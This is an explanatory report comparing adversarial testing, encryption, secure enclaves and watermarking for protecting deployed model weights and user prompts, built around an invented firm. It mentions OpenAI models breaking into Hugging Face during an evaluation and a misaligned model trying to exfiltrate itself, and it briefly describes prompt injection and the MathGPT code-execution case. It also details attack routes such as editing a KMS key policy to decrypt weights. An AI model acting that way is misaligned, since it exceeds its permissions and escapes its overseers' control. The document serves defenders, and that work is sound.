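# Protecting a deployed AI model: adversarial testing, encryption, secure enclaves and watermarking compared

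## What a deployed model exposes and who might attack it

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people use through a chat window, a programming interface or a copy on their own machines. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture (how the numbers fit together) can run the model without its owner's permission. Adversarial testing, encryption, trusted execution environments and watermarking are often discussed together as protections for deployed models, but they do quite different jobs.

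### From a stored file to an answer

A hypothetical firm sells access to a language model with 70 billion weights. The weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each, a common precision for running models. The firm has no data centre, so it rents servers with GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing in AI) from a cloud company. Customers send requests through an API, an interface between their software and the firm's. One customer, a hospital, doesn't want patient notes to leave the building, so the firm has installed a copy of the model on the hospital's servers.

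In the cloud, the weights are stored as files on a disk. When a server starts, it loads them into GPU memory, usually through its ordinary memory. A GPU with 80 GB can't hold 140 GB of weights, so the server splits them across at least two GPUs, and often more, because the GPUs also need memory for computation. This leaves several copies of the model: one in storage, one spread across GPU memory, perhaps another on the server's local drive, and more on each extra server the firm starts at busy hours.

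A customer's prompt then arrives over an encrypted connection. The server decrypts it and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The GPUs run the tokens through the weights and compute a probability for every possible next token. The server picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Meanwhile, GPU memory holds intermediate results derived from the prompt, and the firm's software may log both the prompt and the answer. Disk encryption protects stored data and network encryption protects data in transit, but the weights and the prompt normally sit in memory in readable form during processing, because ordinary software can only compute on unencrypted data.

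### What there is to attack

The weights are the most obvious target. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. An attacker can copy the weights from a disk or a forgotten backup, or read them out of memory. An attacker can also recover a model's parameters or abilities by querying it, which is called model extraction. In a variant called distillation, the attacker trains another model on the answers.

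Users' data are the second asset, and perhaps the most important one for the hospital. Prompts and answers pass through the same memory as the weights and may stay in logs for months. RAND mentions LeftoverLocals, a flaw researchers disclosed in January 2024 that let one program on a shared machine read data another had left in GPU memory. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the NSA wrote with partners in the US and four allied countries, recommends encrypting stored weights, outputs and logs.

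Attackers may also target the model's behaviour. A user may try to get the model to answer requests that the firm trained it to refuse. An outsider can hide instructions in a document that the model will read (prompt injection). Someone with write access to the weights can replace or alter them, and someone with a private copy can retrain the model to stop refusing. An attack on behaviour can also lead to theft. RAND describes MathGPT, an application that used an OpenAI model to turn users' questions into Python code and then ran the code. An attacker's prompts produced code that exposed the application's environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords and keys.

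The last asset is the ability to tell which model produced a given text or image. An attacker can undermine it without stealing anything. A student may pass off the model's essay as their own, or a forger may circulate an offensive paragraph and claim that the firm's model wrote it.

### Who might attack, and where

At the API, the attacker to worry about most is a paying customer. With only an account and patience, this person can copy the model by training another model on its answers, and can also coax it into giving harmful ones. In July 2026, two senior American officials called it "stealing" when Chinese companies trained on the outputs of American models, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. The article cautions that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the Chinese models' ability came from this training and how much from their developers'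 own skill.

The main danger to the stored file is an outside thief who has a stolen password or gets lucky, often because someone else chose the wrong setting. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes how a default in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public. Those documents weren't model weights, but a storage folder that holds weights can have a bad default too. The thief can also be an AI model. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation.

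The keys that unlock the stored file are most exposed to insiders, because some employees must be able to use them. Employees also work in the building, which gives them a large advantage over outside hackers. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in a company conference room. The charge is unproven, and OpenAI says it has no sign that he took weights, source code or customer data.

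The cloud operator has the best view of a model while it runs. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, a page on the AI company's own hosting product, the operator can read anything in a server's memory unless special hardware protection is in place. A firm that trusts the cloud company as a business may still worry about one of its administrators, or about a hacker who has taken over an administrator's account.

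The firm's position is weakest at the hospital, which owns the machines, controls who logs in and faces no time limit. A hospital technician could copy the 140 GB of weights onto a portable drive, and a thief who breaks into the hospital's network could also copy them. The NSA and its partners wrote guidance for organisations that, like the hospital, run a model somebody else built. They recommend that access to the weights require two people acting together. That protects the hospital from outsiders and from a rogue employee, but it does little for the firm if the hospital itself decides to pass the model on.

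A state intelligence service can use all of these routes, as well as others such as bribery, wiretaps or sending someone to apply for a job. It is probably not the leading worry for this firm, since a mid-sized commercial model would be an odd target for a state's best people. It could easily be the leading worry for a frontier developer, though.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND's 2024 study remains the common reference for how strong a defence has to be against whom. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories:

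- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- hard-to-get access to data or networks
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Only five of the 38 attacks are specific to AI, and only two of those (extraction and distillation) work through the model's answers. The other 33 would work about as well against any valuable file. Much of protecting a model is therefore ordinary computer security, and RAND stresses that strong defenses against one category of attack don't make up for gaps in defenses against another.

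The experts then scored how feasible each vector is, from 1 to 5, for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level to match each class. The table shows the size of operation that defines each class, as reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), and one measure that RAND first asks for at the matching level. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

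| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation | A measure new at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encryption of the weights, on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | All keys in a key management system (KMS), a service that holds keys and decides who may use them |
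| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Narrow software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Confidential computing, which protects the weights in memory while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

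These levels are based on informed judgement, not measurement. RAND describes the feasibility scores as a rough centre of expert opinion, and experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

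RAND also assumed that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes theft slower and easier to notice. The invented firm's weights take up only 140 GB, which a thief could copy out in about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. One remedy is to cap how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this, and a rough calculation suggests why. If a thousand-word answer takes about 6 KB, a million answers a day come to 6 GB. With a cap at twice that traffic, a thief using all the spare capacity would need about 23 days to copy the weights. That gives the firm far longer to notice, but it wouldn't stop a patient thief if nobody was looking.

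Later work extends this framework. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same attacker classes to algorithmic insights (the know-how behind a model) and identify 44 attack vectors. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements meant to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its list of assets includes a model's outputs, because a rival could use them for distillation. It also treats a misaligned model that tries to exfiltrate itself as a kind of insider.

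RAND's original security levels cover the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and RAND expressly excluded the misuse of legitimate APIs. A firm could fully meet SL3 and still run a model that gives dangerous advice to anyone who asks cleverly. Meeting a level also doesn't guarantee users' privacy, even where one tool serves both purposes. Anthropic, for example, says it is interested in confidential computing for two separate reasons, to secure its weights and to keep its users' data private.

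### Preventing, detecting, measuring and proving

Preventing an attack means making it fail, for example by ensuring that a thief who gets the file can't read it. Detecting an attack means noticing it, ideally while there is still time to cut the connection. Measuring exposure means estimating how often an attack would succeed, which stops nothing until somebody acts on the result. Proving an attack means showing afterwards, to a court or a sceptical journalist, that it took place and whose property is involved.

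The four protections line up with these verbs rather unevenly.

- Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means that the firm attacks its own model or defences to find failures and estimate how often they occur, so it measures.
- Encryption prevents, by keeping data unreadable to anyone without the key, either in storage (at rest) or during computation (in use), where the protection comes from cryptography alone or from hardware that encrypts memory.
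- A trusted execution environment (TEE) also prevents, by running the model in a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read, and it can supply attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which code is running there.
- Watermarking places a hidden mark that someone can look for later, so it mostly helps to prove.

None of the four methods is designed mainly to detect an attack in progress. For that, the firm needs logs and alarms. NSA and its partners advise operators to watch for very frequent or repetitive inputs, which can be a sign of an automated attack. A watermark detector finds a mark in a file or text, but it won't raise an alarm when someone copies the weights.

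People use "model watermarking" for two techniques. A weight watermark is a deliberate mark in a model's parameters or behaviour, and it helps show whether a given copy came from the firm. An output watermark is a hidden signal in the text or images that a model generates, and it helps show whether the model produced them. If the hospital's copy turned up on a file-sharing site, a weight watermark unique to that copy could point back to the hospital. An output watermark usually could not, because in many designs the serving software adds the signal as it picks each token, and whoever downloads the weights can run them with other software. A teacher with a suspicious essay, by contrast, has only the text to inspect, not the model.

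## Encrypting the stored model and guarding its keys

A thief who copies the firm's encrypted weights from a disk or a forgotten backup gets 140 GB of unreadable data unless they can also get the key. Good modern ciphers are so hard to break that most attackers will go after the key instead. Encrypting the file is therefore easier than deciding where to keep the key and who can use it.

### One key for the file, another for the key

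AWS, Amazon's cloud business, limits its key management system (KMS) to 4 KB of data per encryption request, which is too little for a model's weights. The firm can instead use envelope encryption, which encrypts the weights file with one key and then encrypts that key with a second one.

1. The firm asks the KMS for a data key. The KMS returns two copies, as AWS's *Generate data keys* describes: one readable, and one that the KMS has encrypted ("wrapped") with the second key.
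2. The firm's server encrypts the weights with the readable copy and then erases that copy.
3. The server stores the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key side by side. Neither is any use to a thief without the second key.
4. When a GPU server starts up, it sends the wrapped key to the KMS. The KMS checks that the server has permission, unwraps the key and sends it back, and the server decrypts the weights.

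The second key never leaves the KMS, according to Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*. It often sits in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that runs the cryptography internally and doesn't export its keys.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that under this arrangement, reading the weights requires permission to use a key rather than knowledge of the key itself. The firm can withdraw a permission and log its use, which is hard to do with a secret that somebody has memorised or written down. The data key is the weak spot, because it does leave the KMS. Anyone who copies it from a server's memory can decrypt every copy of that file without using the KMS again.

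### Why 140 GB needs at least three pieces

The firm would probably encrypt the file itself with AES-GCM, which AWS describes as the most widely used encryption algorithm. AES is the cipher, and GCM is a method for applying it to long stretches of data. GCM encrypts successive values of a counter to produce a stream of unpredictable bits, then combines that stream with the weights. The counter starts from a nonce, a number that the firm must use only once with each key. GCM also produces a tag, a short checksum that depends on the key and reveals changes to the data.

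One call to AES-GCM can encrypt at most 2³⁹ − 256 bits, according to *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), a specification published by the American standards agency NIST. The limit comes from the 32-bit counter, which has 2³² − 2 values available for data. Each value covers a 16-byte block, so the total is about 68.7 GB, or just under 64 GiB. Two calls would cover 137.4 GB of the firm's 140 GB file, and the remaining 2.6 GB would need a third.

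Each of the three pieces needs its own nonce. If the firm used the same key and nonce for two pieces, GCM would produce the same stream of bits for both. An attacker could combine the two encrypted pieces to cancel out the stream and reveal how the pieces differ. If one of them came from a public model that the firm had fine-tuned, the attacker could work out the other completely. A repeated nonce can also let an attacker forge tags. Dworkin considers unique nonces almost as important as the secrecy of the key.

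In practice, encryption software usually splits the file into much smaller pieces. The AWS Encryption SDK, a library that encrypts data on the customer's own machine, uses 4 KB pieces by default, or about 34 million for the weights. Small pieces let a server check each tag before it uses the data, instead of processing 64 GiB first, but they use up more nonces. NIST allows at most 2³² calls per key (about 4.3 billion) when software picks nonces at random. A firm that encrypted its weights in 4 KB pieces this way under one key would reach the limit after about 125 copies. AWS avoids the problem by deriving a fresh key for each file and numbering the pieces in order.

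NIST is revising the 2007 specification. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant with a 64-bit counter, which should easily encrypt 140 GB in one call. As of June 2026, NIST had no draft text, so the old limit still applied.

### Three places for the KMS

The most convenient choice is the cloud provider's own KMS, which runs close to the GPU servers and already works with the provider's accounts and permissions. However, the provider then holds both the encrypted weights and the key that decrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider could bypass the access policy and decrypt the model, as could an attacker who compromised the provider or took over the firm's administrator account.

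The firm could instead run a KMS on a machine it owns, where an intruder in the cloud account can't change the policy. But the firm would then have to secure a connection over the internet, protect the keys itself and write the code that checks who is asking for them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this challenging to engineer. A mid-sized firm could easily end up less safe than before if nobody on its staff has built such a system.

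A KMS can also run inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) that runs the model. The TEE generates the key and keeps it inside, so the key doesn't have to cross a network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively mandating this arrangement. It's awkward to build, though, because some TEEs have no permanent storage. The key must then stay in the memory of a TEE that is always running, and a crash would presumably erase it. A KMS in either of the other two places can release the data key only to a TEE that has passed attestation.

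The firm must decide separately where to keep the KMS for the hospital's copy. If the KMS is in the hospital and only software enforces its policy, the hospital's administrators can obtain the key, so the encryption protects the model from outsiders but not from the customer. If the firm keeps the KMS, the hospital's server has to contact the firm whenever it restarts. This wouldn't send any patient notes outside the building, but the hospital couldn't restart its model while the connection was down. The firm could also refuse to release the key once the contract ended, though that wouldn't help if the hospital had already saved the key or the decrypted weights.

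### How an administrator can decrypt the weights

Suppose an attacker steals the password of the firm's cloud administrator, finds the encrypted weights in storage and sees which KMS key protects them. The administrator's account may not have permission to decrypt anything, but it can edit the key policy, the list of who may do what with the key. The attacker uses it to give the account decryption rights. The KMS then unwraps the data key on request, as it would for one of the firm's servers.

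Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this attack on an AWS account, and AWS warns about the underlying problem. Its default policy lets key administrators manage a key but not encrypt or decrypt with it, yet they can change the policy to give themselves that permission. The restriction keeps an honest administrator from decrypting something by accident, but it doesn't stop a dishonest one or someone who has stolen an administrator's password. An auditor should therefore check who can change the key policy as well as who can decrypt the weights.

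AWS records changes to a key's policy in its activity log under the name PutKeyPolicy. Elastic's *AWS KMS Key Policy Updated via PutKeyPolicy* (2026), a detection rule from a security software company, flags each successful change. An attacker might use such a change to give an outside account access, or to keep access after the firm has replaced its stolen passwords.

An alert may still come too late, because the attacker can copy the encrypted file before the policy edit. Copying 140 GB takes a while, but copying an encrypted file may attract little attention. After the edit, the attacker needs only the 32-byte data key, which takes a single request to get. Requiring a second person's approval before any policy edit takes effect would help more, provided the same administrator can't switch that rule off.

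### Rotation, logs and keys kept offline

Key rotation means replacing a key, either on a schedule or after a suspected leak. Replacing the second key takes little work because the firm only has to wrap the small data key again, but it doesn't stop a thief who already has the data key. To replace the data key, the firm has to encrypt all 140 GB again, and the old key still decrypts any copy of the old file that a thief took earlier.

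Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against using the same KMS key for too many copies of a model. If the hospital's copy has its own key, the firm can cut off the hospital's access without disrupting the cloud servers. The benefit is limited, because both copies hold the same weights and a thief needs to decrypt only one.

Logs of key use are unusually easy to interpret in this setting because a GPU server needs the data key only when it starts or restarts. The number of unwrapping requests should therefore roughly match the number of server starts, and a request without a corresponding start warrants prompt investigation.

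For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. An attacker who gets into the network at any other time can't query it. This would suit the hospital's copy, which may restart only a few times a year, but it would be inconvenient in the cloud, where the firm starts extra servers at busy hours and can't wait for someone to connect the KMS.

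Even a thief with no key may find the encrypted file worth taking. The thief can store it and wait for the KMS to leak the key, or for advances in mathematics or quantum computing to weaken the cipher, which security researchers call "harvest now, decrypt later". For model weights, a leaked key seems the more likely way in, since cryptographers generally expect AES with 256-bit keys to withstand quantum computers. Stolen weights also become less useful to the thief over time, because a commercial model loses much of its value within a few years, while patient notes in a stolen log stay sensitive for much longer.

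### Signing the model file

An attacker may want to change the weights rather than read them, and some forms of encryption offer little protection against this. In counter mode without an authentication tag, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted weights, and the server loads them without an error. GCM adds a tag that lets the server detect the change, as long as the attacker doesn't have the key.

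Anyone who has the data key can create tags as well as check them. A hospital technician with that key could decrypt the model, alter it and encrypt it again with a valid tag. A digital signature solves this by using two keys. The firm computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte does, and signs it with a private key that stays with the firm. The loading software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't make them.

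The signature check only helps if the loading software requires it and already has the correct public key. An attacker who controls the machine can remove the check, so the signature mainly protects the firm's own servers and honest customers. Unless the software also checks the version number, an attacker can substitute an older version that the firm signed. The signature also doesn't verify how the model behaves. If somebody planted a backdoor during training, the firm will sign it along with the rest of the model.

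### CryptoTensors, an encrypted model format

Many language models come as Safetensors files, a format from Hugging Face. Each file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of the model's weights). Software reads the header first and then loads each tensor when needed. If the firm encrypts the whole file, the software must decrypt all of it before it can read the header or load any tensor.

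*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the format to encrypt only the tensors and leave the header readable. Each tensor gets its own random data key and nonce, and a master key wraps all the data keys. Encrypting each tensor separately also avoids the 64 GiB limit. The 707 tensors in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, average about 90 MB.

The header also contains the wrapped keys, the tags, a signature and two access policies. When the software loads a model, it first checks the signature and then the local policy, which may, for example, require a particular machine. Next it sends the header and some facts about the machine to a key broker, a remote service that checks the other policy and returns the master key. The software can then decrypt tensors as it needs them.

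Encryption makes loading much slower, as the researchers' measurements show for two common programs that run language models.

| Model | Transformers, plain | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, plain | vLLM, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 s | 2.7 s | 0.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 s | 25.6 s | 1.7 s | 27.1 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 s | 107.7 s | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |

Once loaded, the encrypted model runs at almost the same speed as the plain one. In Transformers, Qwen3-32B produced 10.4 tokens per second from the encrypted file and 10.3 from the plain one. Loading is slow mainly because Zhu and colleagues' prototype copies data around in memory. When they timed one tensor of about 300 MiB, decryption took 0.06 of the 0.41 seconds and copying took nearly all the rest. At that rate, the firm's 140 GB would take about three minutes to load, including 25 seconds for decryption.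 Better software could probably remove most of the extra loading time.

The security of the design is harder to judge, because the researchers measured only its overhead. They assume the key broker is trustworthy and leave its protection out of scope, though the policy attack would happen there. The readable header also reveals the names and shapes of the tensors, and therefore much of the architecture. The broker sends out the master key, which would stay inside the KMS in ordinary envelope encryption. Once the hospital's server has received this key, the hospital can open every file that uses it.

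The signature also has a gap. It covers the header, which contains the tags but not the tensors themselves. GCM's tags don't prevent someone who knows the key from altering a tensor and then adjusting a single 16-byte block (eight weights) so that the old tag still matches and the signature remains valid. Adding an ordinary hash of each tensor to the signed header would close the gap.

CryptoTensors can also encrypt only some of a model's tensors. Encrypting a random 10% of the tensors in Qwen3-8B added about 5% to the time needed to save the file. The researchers suggest that a developer might encrypt only the parts it has fine-tuned, but they didn't test how well an attacker could rebuild the hidden tensors from the rest. Until someone does, the firm would be wise to encrypt every tensor.

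### Models inside phone apps

A model inside a phone app poses the same problem as the hospital's, but on a few million phones. The developer gives the file to strangers, and the app has to be able to decrypt it on their phones. The key therefore ends up on the phone, whether it ships with the file in the app's code or the app fetches it from a server.

An attacker starts by unpacking the app, which is an archive of files, and looking for the model. If the model isn't encrypted, the attacker can copy it straight from the archive. Even an encrypted model can be stolen without finding the key, because the attacker can run the app on a phone with debugging tools, wait for the app to decrypt the model and copy it from memory.

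A stronger cipher wouldn't stop the attack on the running app, because the app itself decrypts the model. Encryption still protects the model from people who only unpack the app, and a developer who supplies the key from a server can at least stop giving it to new copies.

### When the model starts running

The firm's cloud servers have the same weakness as the phones, because they have to decrypt the weights before they can use them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat full decryption as a requirement for running a model. CryptoTensors keeps each tensor decrypted in memory, which is why the model runs at normal speed.

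A server may run for weeks, and the weights stay decrypted in its memory the whole time, even though the file on disk remains encrypted and the KMS may be offline. An administrator at the cloud company who can read that memory can copy the weights without a key.

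## Computing on data that stays encrypted

If data stayed encrypted while the model ran, an administrator who could read the server's memory would learn nothing from it. Two cryptographic methods make this possible without special hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, while secure multiparty computation splits the numbers among several computers so that no single one can read them. Both work on language models, but they are very slow. Most published systems use them to hide the customer's prompt from the server, not the firm's weights.

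### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying numbers derived from the prompt by the model's weights and adding the products. With weights (3, 5) and numbers from the prompt (2, 4), the result is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26.

A toy cipher shows how a server can compute this without seeing the prompt. The customer picks a secret number, say 1,001, and adds a random multiple of it to each part of the prompt. The 2 becomes 2 + 5 × 1,001 = 5,007, and the 4 becomes 4 + 8 × 1,001 = 8,012. The server computes 3 × 5,007 + 5 × 8,012 = 55,081 and sends it back. The customer divides by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, which is 26. The server can also multiply the two encrypted numbers together, and dividing that product by 1,001 leaves a remainder of 8, which is 2 × 4.

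This cipher is easy to break, so real schemes also add a little random noise to each encrypted number. The noise grows with every operation, especially multiplication, and eventually ruins the result. CKKS, the scheme used in most of the work on language models, therefore allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row. After that, the server must run bootstrapping, a slow procedure that makes more multiplications possible without decrypting anything.

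CKKS packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block and works on all of them at once. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cerium* that its only basic operations are addition, multiplication and rotation, which shifts the positions of the packed numbers. These are enough to multiply by a matrix of weights, and multiplying by an unencrypted weight takes less computation than multiplying two encrypted numbers.

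### Why softmax is expensive

When a model generates a token, it scores how relevant each earlier token is. The softmax function turns these scores into proportions that add up to 1, by computing *e*ˣ for each score *x* and dividing by the total. CKKS has no exponentials or division. It also lacks the square roots that keep a transformer's numbers at a steady scale, and the curved activation functions between the transformer's layers.

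The server has to replace each of these with a polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication. A polynomial is accurate only over a chosen range. A wider range usually requires a higher degree, which means more multiplications in a row and often more bootstrapping. The server can't read the numbers, so it can't check whether they fall within the range. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure the ranges on sample text beforehand and widen them by a factor of 1.2. An unusual prompt could still produce numbers outside these ranges and spoil the answer.

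One method halves the scores repeatedly and computes softmax on the resulting small numbers. Then, once for each halving, it squares the proportions and rescales them to add up to 1. This avoids approximating the exponential with a high-degree polynomial, but every round of squaring needs another division or a similar operation.

Division is surprisingly slow for a step that handles a single number. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) timed softmax over 1,024 scores at 44.1 seconds in CKKS alone. Moving only the division to TFHE, a second homomorphic scheme that looks up results in a table, cut the time to 22.2 seconds. Moving the exponentials as well raised it to 57.9 seconds, because TFHE handles numbers one by one.

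In their measurements of an earlier system, non-linear steps took over 70% of the time needed to generate a token. When Fan and colleagues adapted an older design to read a 128-token prompt, however, matrix multiplication took 44.8 of the 59.2 seconds per layer, and non-linear steps took only 5.3. Much of the multiplication time went into converting weights to a form CKKS can use. A long prompt fills the encrypted blocks with useful numbers, whereas a single new token leaves many of them nearly empty but requires the same computation per block.

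### Splitting the prompt between two servers

Multiparty computation often uses secret sharing. The customer splits the prompt (2, 4) into two shares that add up to it, (7, 9) and (−5, −5), and sends one to each server.

- The first server computes 3 × 7 + 5 × 9 = 66.
- The second server computes 3 × (−5) + 5 × (−5) = −40.
- The customer adds the two results and gets 26.

Neither server sees the prompt, but both know the weights.

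Small shares like these could give away a rough idea of the prompt. Real schemes use random shares and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed limit. If the limit is 100, the shares might be (71, 38) and (31, 66). The servers compute 403 and 423 and keep the last two digits, 03 and 23, which again add up to 26. Each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so neither server can learn anything about the prompt from its own shares. But if the servers pool their shares, they can read the prompt immediately, so the customer needs to find two operators who won't collude.

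The servers can add shares and multiply them by known weights without communicating. Attention is harder because it multiplies pairs of numbers that both come from the prompt. If the servers hold *a* as *a*₁ + *a*₂ and *b* as *b*₁ + *b*₂, the product includes *a*₁*b*₂ and *a*₂*b*₁, which neither server can compute alone. They have to exchange disguised values, typically using random numbers prepared in advance. *FuseFSS* (2026) counts the time spent generating this material and its size as separate parts of each run's overhead.

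Softmax needs many such exchanges, so the network connection can become the bottleneck. In one three-party test, LLaMA-7B took about 200 seconds to generate one token from an eight-token prompt, and the parties exchanged 1.8 GB of data. Some systems replace the slow functions with faster approximations. *SharedRequest* (2026) describes one such system, MPCFormer, which combines the approximations with distillation, so the customer gets answers from a slightly different model.

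The customer's own computer can also replace the second server. This removes the risk of collusion between servers, but the customer has to stay online and do part of the work. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines such a protocol with homomorphic encryption. On BERT-base, a small language model, it ran 1.9 to 3.5 times faster than homomorphic encryption alone, with nearly the same accuracy on selected tasks.

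### Who can read what

| Arrangement | Prompt | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption, with the model on one server | Hidden from the server's operator | Readable on the server |
| Two-party protocol between customer and server | Hidden from the server's operator | Usually readable on the server, hidden from the customer |
| Two servers that share only the prompt | Hidden unless the servers collude | Readable on both servers |
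| Several servers that share both prompt and weights | Hidden unless enough servers collude | Hidden unless enough servers collude |

The first three arrangements don't solve the invented firm's original problem. The cloud administrator can no longer read the hospital's prompts but can still copy the weights from memory. Fan and colleagues say explicitly that they don't protect the weights, and Jayashankar and colleagues assume that the server holds them unencrypted. The firm could encrypt its weights too, but every multiplication would then involve two encrypted numbers, and the firm and its customers would need a way to use compatible keys without exposing each other's data.

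Homomorphic encryption could help the firm by making the hospital's copy of the model unnecessary. The hospital would send encrypted notes to the firm's cloud servers and decrypt the answers itself, so it would have to accept its notes leaving the building. The firm might still have to give the hospital some of the weights. In Fan and colleagues' design, the customer's computer uses a table from the model to convert each token into a list of numbers, then encrypts the list. Sharing that table is harmless with Llama, whose weights anyone can download, but it would reveal part of a secret model.

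The server's operator also learns some things, such as the prompt's length and the number of tokens generated. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, can leak more. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the part a token activates can reveal information about that token to the server, and proposes a protocol that hides which part is activated.

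### How fast the newest systems are

The best recent results use Llama-3-8B, which has about a ninth as many weights as the firm's model. Some papers report only the time taken to read the prompt. *Cerium* (Jayashankar and colleagues) spreads this work across several GPUs, while Fan and colleagues used one. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a specialised design, which *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later reimplemented with automatic planning. Other papers, including *ROSETTA* and its predecessor, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), report the time taken to generate each new token.

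| System | Work measured | Nvidia hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Reading 128 private tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s |
| You and colleagues | Reading 128 private tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| Park and colleagues, as cited by You | Reading a prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 20 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Reading a prompt | Several GPUs | 43 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Reading 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s |
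| Yu and colleagues (*Cachemir*) | Generating one token | GPU | 1.6 min |
| Yu and colleagues (*ROSETTA*) | Generating one token | One A100 | 5.2–6.8 min |

At 5.2 minutes per token, a 200-token answer would take over 17 hours, not counting the time to read the prompt. *Cachemir*'s much lower figure may be optimistic. *ROSETTA*, which shares three authors with *Cachemir*, reimplemented that system and reported 8.2 to 9.8 minutes per token. *ROSETTA* also estimated total times from measurements of individual components.

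The loss of accuracy is small. *Cachemir*'s approximations left Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, unchanged at 8.83 per word on Wikitext. *ROSETTA*'s raised perplexity by an average of 1.6% across five datasets. *ROSETTA* tested its approximations on an unencrypted model, which is understandable because the encrypted one is slow, but this is weaker evidence than a long encrypted run would be.

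*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich, puts the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times, in both speed and size. A rough calculation suggests this is still about right for speed. Llama-3-8B takes 16 GB at two bytes per weight, and an A100 can read about 2 TB of memory per second, so unencrypted generation takes at least 8 milliseconds per token. *Cachemir*'s reported time is about 12,000 times that minimum, and *ROSETTA*'s fastest is nearly 40,000 times. These ratios are somewhat too high because real servers don't reach the minimum. But an ordinary server can handle many customers' requests together, so the gap in cost per answer could be larger.

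Newer systems are nevertheless much faster than older ones. You et al. ran BERT-base in 24.6 seconds on one A100, compared with 602 seconds reported in 2025 for an earlier system. Memory use has also fallen. Jayashankar et al. found that Llama-3-8B would need 112 TB, about 7,000 times the size of its weights, and then reduced this by a factor of more than 100.

Even so, a TEE typically slows a model by only a few percent, so it's the more realistic choice for most firms. It can also take over the steps that cryptography handles badly. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, run softmax and other non-linear steps inside a TEE and send the weight multiplications to an ordinary GPU. The TEE adds a random mask to the data before sending it, then subtracts the mask's effect from the result. In their tests, this cut the share of tokens an attacker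 could reconstruct from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%.

The weights remain readable on the GPU, however, and the masks may be weaker than they look. To save work, the TEE builds every mask from a fixed set of patterns that the GPU's operator knows. The set has fewer patterns than each token has numbers to hide, so some combinations of those numbers appear to reach the GPU unmasked.

### Harmful answers, copying and dishonest servers

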